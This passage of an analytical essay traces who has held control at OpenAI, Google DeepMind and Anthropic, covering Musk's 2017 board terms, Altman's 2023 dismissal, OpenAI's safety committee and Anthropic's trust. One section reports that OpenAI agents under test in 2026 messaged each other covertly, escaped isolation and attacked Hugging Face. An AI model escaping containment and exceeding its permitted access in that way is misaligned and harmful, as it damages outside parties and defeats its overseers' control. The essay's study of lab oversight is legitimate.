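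Musk set out his own terms for the board in an email of 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would in practice hold three more seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to about twelve people, or sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Musk calculated that on a board of sixteen the four founders would have seven votes between them and he would have 25% influence, the least he was comfortable with. He expected close votes to be very rare, and wrote that if everyone else they had asked to join the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

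Musk's four seats would have been a majority on a board of seven, a third of a board of twelve and a quarter of a board of sixteen, so his control would have shrunk as the board grew. But the board could add a director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once the board had seven members, any two of Musk's appointees could have blocked further additions, so Musk could have decided when his majority ended. The same rule would have protected the other directors, since any two of them could have stopped Musk from adding allies to the board.

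Two days after that email, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It was meant to become the new OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Musk also told the others that he would need to be its chief executive.

### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September, when they were close to signing, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. For example, he had said that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he hated being one. They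 shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

If they reported Musk's reason accurately, it was very close to pure ambition for control. They stated it to him directly, and he didn't dispute it in his replies that day, though he wasn't answering point by point.

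The email's writers also criticised Altman. They couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function", a machine learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimise. They didn't know why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. But they also credited him with having "stood his ground" on long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore the question. He could have done so because he opposed one-person control on principle or because he wanted the post himself. They couldn't tell which after working with him for almost two years, so a stranger reading the emails should be slow to decide.

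Sutskever and Brockman were hardest on themselves. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from pressing the question of control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They also admitted that they had not said everything they thought during the negotiation.

The two men who made this admission were not asking to rule anything. They offered to give up personal control and make themselves easy to fire if working with Musk required it. A filter that screened out everyone with a strong ambition for control might well have let both of them through, yet they nearly gave one man control of the company because the deal would have made them rich. Adverse selection for ambition therefore doesn't need to affect every selector, since one person who wants control may be enough if the others have something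 to lose by objecting.

Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them either to do something on their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they had firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. By then the mistrust was mutual. Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, and that he wanted ten days away to decide how much he still wanted to work with them.

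Musk next proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, but according to OpenAI, the team didn't want to work there. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he left its board. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically.

### Brockman's journal and Musk's version

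Musk tells a different story. He says he gave about $38 million to a charity, and the people running it turned it into a business and got rich. In his court filing, he says he insisted that any new company support the nonprofit's mission, while his co-founders "secretly had other plans". He testified that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 talks, and that he thought his stake should reflect his contribution as the largest backer.

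Musk's best documents come from Brockman's private journal. On 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a "b-corp" (their shorthand for a public benefit corporation) three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him, and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt". *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that during the negotiations Brockman had called the talks the only chance to get out from under Musk. He went on, "Is he the 'glorious leader' that I would pick?" Soon after, he asked, "Financially what will take me to $1B?"

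*The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts with OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI says Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a period and agreeing not to recruit its staff. According to the company, they thought it would be deceptive to accept and then create a for-profit company without him, so they never accepted, and "no one ever lied to Elon". It admits that they privately considered removing Musk from the board, but says they decided against it partly because Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong.

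The longer extracts help OpenAI. In the notes from that same day, Sutskever says he could also be happy with a nonprofit, which doesn't sound much like a settled secret plan. The extracts also show that Musk's filing quoted his own words selectively. It quotes him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic, but in the notes of the September call he asks how to turn it into something philanthropic that is also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". Even with OpenAI's explanation, though, it is awkward that Brockman predicted Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company without him. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit, which fell short of a promise but left out part of what Brockman wanted.

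At the trial, Brockman valued his stake in OpenAI at almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given $29 billion of it to the charity, and Brockman answered that the nonprofit itself now held more than $150 billion of equity. These exchanges are about money and candour, while the part of Brockman's journal that bears on control is his question about a "glorious leader". There, as one of the people choosing who would control AGI, he doubts whether one man should.

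Altman testified, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), that Musk had claimed to want control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect. He said that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk replied that he hadn't thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children". OpenAI had published a similar account in January. Both accounts come from Musk's opponents more than eight years after the conversation, and even in Altman's telling the answer was offhand. But Musk's email about the board did lack a rule for what would happen to his seats after his death, and shares in an ordinary company pass to the owner's heirs.

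This historical record comes from litigation between competitors. Each side chose what to quote, and both had a commercial interest in making the other look unfit to run an AI company. Each could also expose what the other had cut, as OpenAI did with the call notes. Anything that embarrassed both sides, or that the founders settled by phone, is less likely to have come out. The 2017 emails are still better evidence than the 2026 testimony, because the people writing them were trying to reach a deal with each other, not persuade a jury.

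### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued in February 2024, and the trial began in late April 2026. He asked that OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $134 billion and that Altman and Brockman be removed from their posts. All the defendants denied wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said in January 2026 that a jury must decide whether Altman promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026), but the jury did not reach that question.

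On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought his two main claims too late. He alleged that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust by misusing money he gave for a charitable purpose, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. A third claim, that Microsoft had helped them breach the trust, failed with the first. The advisory jury's finding didn't bind the judge, but she adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims.

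The old emails were evidence of when Musk understood what was happening to OpenAI, which mattered because the law gave him two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. He testified that he had come to understand it in three phases, the last around 2022. But old tweets, emails and term sheets suggested that he had reached this view years before the cut-off dates (The Ringer, 2026).

The court therefore did not rule on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business. Nobody asked the jury to decide whether Musk would have become a dictator. So the verdict does not prove that Altman behaved well or that Musk's account of 2017 is false.

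Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The trial had dealt with only three of his dozens of claims, and Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that his lawyer Steven Molo planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal before the rest were resolved. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported, because whether Musk sued in time was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. The reports from May record only his plan to appeal and no decision from a higher court.

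### Why nobody got control

The founding of OpenAI supports the premise about filters in one respect. The four men in these talks had come forward partly because they feared what someone else would do with AGI, and two of them wanted to be chief executive. Fear of a rival is a poor guide to motive, as seen in the race model. Musk's terms are slightly better evidence of his motive. His fear of DeepMind explains why he wanted OpenAI to win, but it explains why he had to run OpenAI only if he believed it would lose under anyone else. He may have believed that, given the odds he quoted in 2018. He was also the main donor, and people who provide most of a company's money usually expect most of the votes.

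It would help to know how founders of other companies talk when they divide up power. Many startups probably have equally bitter arguments about titles and shares, and OpenAI is hard to compare with other frontier labs because none of them has had so many of its early emails read out in court. This one case can show that some founders wanted control, but not that the filters had concentrated that ambition.

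The outcome counts against the cruder versions of the argument. Nobody got one-person control in 2017, even though Musk, who asked for it, was rich, famous and badly needed. Sutskever and Brockman risked their own expected fortunes to object, as one would hope selectors would do when self-interest conflicts with a stated public purpose. Musk left without the company, and according to OpenAI he encouraged the others as he left to pursue their own plan for raising billions.

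Musk was stopped by two people he couldn't easily replace, not by a rule or a board, and they refused to sign only at a very late stage. He had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they thought that once the company was really on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". If they were right, the check that worked in 2017 would be weakest when AGI was close, and someone choosing an AI ruler at that point would have far less to fear from a colleague's resignation.

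The refusal also applied to only one company. Musk later founded a competing lab, xAI, now part of SpaceX, which he controls. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive. Its board dismissed him in 2023, but he returned within five days.

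## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, and what replaced that board

Formally, Altman was easy to remove. A nonprofit controlled the companies that did OpenAI's business, and in November 2023 its board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. None of the three owned shares in OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024), but had no seat on the board.

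OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any of the others in writing, without warning or a meeting. The dismissal was possible because three people had already left the board, which reduced the votes needed from five of nine to four of six. Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats, so all four of the other directors had to agree.

This board was an institutional check, and on 17 November it removed Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

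### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, Bloomberg reported. He had already put doubts about Altman's motives in writing in 2017. In 2023, at the board's request, he and others compiled about 70 pages of internal messages, documents and photographs. The file alleged that Altman had a consistent pattern of lying and had misled senior managers and the board, particularly about safety.

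Much of what the public knows about this file comes from a 16,000-word investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the New Yorker in April 2026. They wrote that memos by Sutskever, Amodei and other staff amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Some directors took the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a job on which humanity's future depended. The article also reports on matters well beyond the dismissal. The podcast interview *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) covers its findings on possible fraud, safety at OpenAI and Altman's dealings in the Gulf.

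Both memo writers whom Semafor names later founded competing companies. Sutskever also had a personal grievance, because Altman had reduced his role at OpenAI in October 2023. That doesn't make the memos false, but they gave only the case against Altman, and the directors acted before hearing his side.

Most of the allegations concern honesty, not ambition for control. Dishonesty bears most directly on control when a chief executive misleads his own board, because that weakens the people who can overrule him, whether or not he intends it. The board made this kind of accusation publicly on the day it dismissed Altman. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2023) said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", but gave no example.

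### Five days in November

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call, five to ten minutes before it took effect. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers resigned after him. Murati and several investors reportedly began working to bring Altman back.

On 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. Two other executives had reportedly turned the job down, and Amodei had declined to discuss a possible merger of OpenAI and Anthropic. The next day Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join a new AI research team there, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the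 dismissal. Shear threatened to quit unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The two sides had reached a deal by 22 November.

The people on Altman's side wanted him back for different reasons, and each group had something different to threaten.

| Group | What it wanted | What it could threaten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four directors | A chief executive they could trust | To keep Altman out, whatever that did to the company |
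| Staff | Altman back, the directors gone and, for those with shares, a chance to sell them | To resign together |
| Investors such as Thrive Capital and Sequoia | Altman back and their investment safe | To drop the pending share sale |
| Microsoft | A partner that still worked, and a seat on the board | To hire Altman and everyone who followed him |

The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive, and nobody challenged it in court. But most of OpenAI's value lay in the knowledge of employees who could quit, and almost all of them threatened to. Such a threat is usually hard to believe because most people need their salaries, but Microsoft made this one credible by offering them jobs.

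Staff also had a financial reason to sign the letter supporting Altman. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. At that price, someone who owned a hundred-thousandth of the company held $860,000 in shares. Such a person could have thought the directors were right about Altman and still signed. Toner later said that many employees also feared retaliation if they didn't support him. The letter is good evidence of how much power the staff had, but these two motives make it poor evidence of what they thought about Altman's honesty.

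The directors made their own position worse. They gave Microsoft little notice and had no public evidence to offer when staff, investors and their own second choice of chief executive asked for it. A board that had lined up a successor, warned its main partner and published even a short list of examples might have held out longer. The episode shows that a board's votes are not enough by themselves to remove the head of a frontier lab when staff, investors and the main partner all oppose it, but it doesn't prove that a board can never do so.

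### What each side gave up

According to the New Yorker, Altman insisted that all the directors who had backed his removal resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman gave up their own seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Taylor had reportedly been on a list of possible directors that investors drew up during the talks. Sutskever lost his seat, and Fortune (2023) reported that Altman was still discussing how Sutskever could continue to work at OpenAI.

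The dispute supports the premise that lab heads will be the selectors, because the chief executive prevailed over the body with the formal power to remove him. But he had the help of people who wanted OpenAI to keep growing. Nobody knows whether they would have fought for him if the board had dismissed him for trying to slow the company down, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that in that case he would have been the one forced out.

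### "Did not mandate removal"

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the board said it had full confidence in Altman and Brockman and published a few paragraphs summarizing the findings. According to the New Yorker, WilmerHale never issued a written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman later said that the new directors had heard the details in oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this.

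OpenAI's summary attributes the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. It faulted the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. They had believed that removing him would reduce OpenAI's internal problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

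That last phrase concerns only whether the board had to dismiss Altman, which is narrower than the question most people were asking. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when nothing obliges it to. WilmerHale also found that the statement of 17 November accurately recounted the board's decision and reasons. The directors had therefore said what they really thought, but the summary does not settle whether they were right or whether Altman had misled them.

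The findings count against the popular story that a cautious board had tried to stop a reckless product. They are weaker evidence that Altman had done nothing wrong. Taylor and Summers had joined the board through the deal that brought him back, so a finding that he had to go would have undone the settlement that gave them their seats. They may have been fair, but without a written report outsiders have to take their word for it. When Altman rejoined the board that month along with three newcomers, it had seven members, and D'Angelo was the only one who had voted to remove him.

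### What his colleagues said, and what he answered

In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the launch of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She said he had also given directors "inaccurate information" about the company's few formal safety processes. Two executives, she said, had reported "psychological abuse" by Altman to the board and supplied screenshots to document lying and manipulation.

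Even if Toner is right about the safety processes, her account is compatible with WilmerHale's, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety without thinking any particular product is dangerous. But she was defending her own decision, and the people who now run the board had looked at the record and expressed full confidence in Altman.

Two years later, Murati testified by video deposition in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. She said that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, Bloomberg reported. She also recalled Musk "creating chaos" among top executives, so her testimony didn't only help his case. Murati is a more persuasive witness than most because she had worked to bring Altman back in 2023, though she has since started her own AI company. On one day of the trial, the jury heard from a director who had voted to dismiss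 Altman, former safety employee Rosie Campbell, and an expert on nonprofit governance. All three suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 and disputed the testimony against his leadership (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he was trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. When Molo asked whether business associates had called him a liar, he said, "I have heard people say that" (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026)). He denied helping to steal a charity and said he found the idea hard even to comprehend. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that no AI leader could easily claim the moral high ground.

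Several people who worked closely with Altman, in different jobs and at different times, have made similar complaints about his honesty, some of them under oath. That is a good reason to take the complaints seriously, but neither WilmerHale's published summary nor the jury's verdict decided whether he had told any particular lie. The complaints are also weak evidence of whether he wants to be the one who decides. The best evidence on that is how he behaved in those five days, and it is mixed. He fought hard to return and wanted his opponents gone, but he accepted being off the board for four months.

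### Leaving OpenAI, and keeping quiet

Sutskever and Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time before reaching "a breaking point".

That month the public also learned about OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company could lose their equity. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision to cancel equity, and critics accused him of lying about that. Outsiders can't easily tell what he knew. The agreements took away much of the freedom to speak that people normally gain when they resign over safety. They also distorted the public record, because former employees with the most shares had the most reason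 to say nothing.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, who wrote to its safety committee about it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that conduct which was normal a month earlier now seems to be grounds for sudden dismissal, and that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They deny leaking to the press and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. Two of them had worked on the investigation of OpenAI's worst security incident. This is their side of an employment dispute, but if their former colleagues are afraid to speak, the directors who oversee safety will hear less from the people best placed to warn them.

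### The conditions set by two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake and formal control. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object, and they used this leverage to obtain about 20 commitments.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair may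 attend every meeting of the company's board but may not be a director.

These powers are stronger than the old board's in two respects. The 2023 directors could dismiss the chief executive, but the published rules of the time gave them no such precise means of stopping one product. They also had nobody to appeal to, whereas the memorandum names the Superior Court in San Francisco for disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

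The new structure also has weak points. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, and the memorandum lets the foundation's board decide whether to give them up. The foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, but this requirement doesn't give the Attorney General a veto. The committee's approval right over the company is in a separate contract that OpenAI hasn't published.

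Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and AI policy advocates that had campaigned against the restructuring, said in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who later signed the coalition's assessment of OpenAI's compliance, said at the time that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just "words on paper".

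### The chief executive decides first

The safety committee began as something much weaker. When OpenAI (2024) created it, in the same month that Leike left, Altman was one of its four members and it could only make recommendations. He left it that September, when it also gained the authority to delay launches, Fortune (2024) reported. The company's internal rules still give him the first decision on a release, though. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays down the following steps for models with potentially dangerous capabilities:

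1. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the tests and recommends whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and its chair.
2. The chief executive or designate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. They can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".
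3. The safety committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

The order matters because a release goes ahead unless somebody objects. The committee's members are part-time directors who rely on the company for most of what they know, so a chief executive could avoid a veto by telling them late or leaving out something important. The 2023 board accused Altman of something close to this. If each release required the committee's signature, the chief executive would have to persuade the committee first. The contract behind the approval right may contain such a rule, but the published framework does not.

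### Has anyone used the power to halt a release?

The committee has delayed releases, but there is no public record of it stopping one for good. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, asked the committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to say, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice and that its questions before final review had held up other models many times. He said nobody had pushed back.

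This testimony is the best evidence that OpenAI's controls have any effect. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes it and counts OpenAI as compliant on this point, though it criticizes the company on many others. The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and over what risk. The chief executive may never have resisted because he respects the committee, or because the committee never asked for a major sacrifice.

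Two later events would be more demanding tests if the committee's part in them were known. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had said in its framework that it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the document before any model got there. Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its safeguards instead. OpenAI had paused some of the model's training, and its *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, stronger encryption and wider monitoring among the protections it added, but does not mention the safety committee. Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* that the company scrapped a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra,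 later that month over safety concerns. Cancelling a model is more drastic than delaying one, but it counts as a use of the halting power only if the committee ordered it.

Halting a release also does nothing about harm that a model causes before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs these events from OpenAI's technical report and other accounts. Agents meant to work separately had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

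The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could have intervened if it had known about the earlier warnings. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident.

The committee may also lack the staff to investigate for itself. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although the foundation had hired people to give away money. At the trial, Taylor called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the company's team that assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

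*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, announces that four outside research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within. If their findings reach the committee directly, the committee will depend less on what the chief executive chooses to pass on.

### Nearly the same people on both boards

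The foundation's power over the company's directors depends on its willingness to use it against them, and the two boards have mostly the same members. Until September 2026, nine people, including Altman and Taylor, sat on both boards, and only Kolter sat on the foundation's alone. Two directors who joined both boards that July run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

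The attorneys general had anticipated this problem. Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The second such director is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021 and then worked on testing AI models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and its safety committee in September 2026, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. California's version of the condition asks for "at least one current" director in addition to the chair. Read literally, that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, so Christiano would not qualify.

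Christiano does not seem to have joined OpenAI's board to reassure the public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He adds that joining does not mean he endorses OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify from outside.

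Some fellow researchers were unhappy with Christiano's decision. One argued online that ties to OpenAI had made safety researchers, including him, behave with less integrity. Others asked whether he had signed one of the company's exit agreements. He said he had, but disagreed with them about its legal and practical effect. He also said he owns no OpenAI equity. His appointment is a small counterexample to the idea that only people who crave control reach such positions, although his power is limited. If the foundation's board has eleven members and decides by majority, he and Kolter would need four of the nine directors who also sit on the company's board to vote with them.

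Those votes would matter most if the committee ordered a halt and the chief executive released the model anyway. The foundation could then go to court over its contract, and the California Attorney General could enforce the memorandum. If neither worked quickly enough, the foundation would have to replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. It would then face the kind of opposition the board faced in 2023, with far more to lose than that board's independent directors, who held no shares. The foundation's stake is now worth close to $200 billion and would fall along with everyone else's. Staff and investors lose very little when a model is delayed by a few weeks, which may be why nobody has pushed back so far.

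## Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose founders proposed limits on themselves

OpenAI accepted its strongest limits when two attorneys general could have objected to its restructuring. The founders of DeepMind and Anthropic asked for limits much earlier, before any official pressed them to. Their requests are hard to reconcile with the claim that lab founders simply seek control, unless the limits they asked for mostly constrained somebody else.

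### DeepMind asks Google for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. They made the sale conditional on Google setting up an ethics board and keeping DeepMind's technology out of military use. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in the Economist's magazine *1843* that the two sides had signed an agreement giving this board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The board's membership was secret, but the three founders reportedly sat on it.

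At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's founders described a plan to separate from Google as a "global interest company". Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had discussed a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. The talks lasted for years. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that Google had ended them, and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

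Google's reasons were probably commercial. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. A company that covers losses that large is unlikely to give up its rights to the results, and by then AI was central to Google's own products. DeepMind's founders also had little left to bargain with, because they had sold their company seven years before Google gave its answer. Sutskever and Brockman could refuse Musk in 2017 because they hadn't yet signed anything.

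Their request is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it first looks. An ethics board and a separate legal structure would have limited Google, and founders with seats on that board would have had more say over AGI than they had as Google employees. The request would therefore have appealed to people who wanted to control AGI themselves as well as to people who thought nobody should control it alone. Hassabis's decision to stay after the refusal, in a job where several people can overrule him, counts slightly in his favour.

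Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged DeepMind with another Google lab in 2023 and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. Hassabis reports to Pichai, and Alphabet's directors can replace Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the shareholder votes, so they can replace the directors. This counts against the premise that lab heads would choose the AI ruler. If Google ever supplied one, Hassabis would have a good deal of influence over its training, but Pichai, Page and Brin could override him, and none of them reached his position by running a frontier lab.

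The condition about military use has also weakened. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons, and Hassabis was one of two executives who signed the post about the new principles. He may have come to believe the change was right. But founders who sell their company can keep such limits only as long as the owner agrees. Anthropic, which has no parent company, kept its own limits on military use, and this led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

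### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people who have their own should go and pursue it with colleagues they trust. People would say this whether they wanted to achieve something or to be in charge, so what the founders did with their new authority is more informative about their motives.

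They planned from the start to give some of it away. Their first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a committee that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains how this committee became the trust and why the founders thought a public benefit corporation wasn't enough. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue such a company's directors, so the public can't hold directors accountable for ignoring its interests. The founders therefore created a special kind of stockholder, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and whose legal purpose is the same as Anthropic's.

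Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They came from policy research, global health charities and AI safety, and one of them was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments and consider their views. Morley and his co-authors were Anthropic's outside lawyers when it designed the trust, and they present this requirement as a way to balance independence with accountability. It gives Amodei a say, though not a veto, in choosing the people who are supposed to check him.

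The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which at first let it elect one of the company's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and the company promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The board later grew to seven, so a majority required four. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that directors appointed by the trust now formed the majority.

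The trust's majority lasted only a few weeks. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had also elected, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). For at least four months, the board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so in the months before the listing, three votes on Amodei's side could usually have beaten the trust's three.

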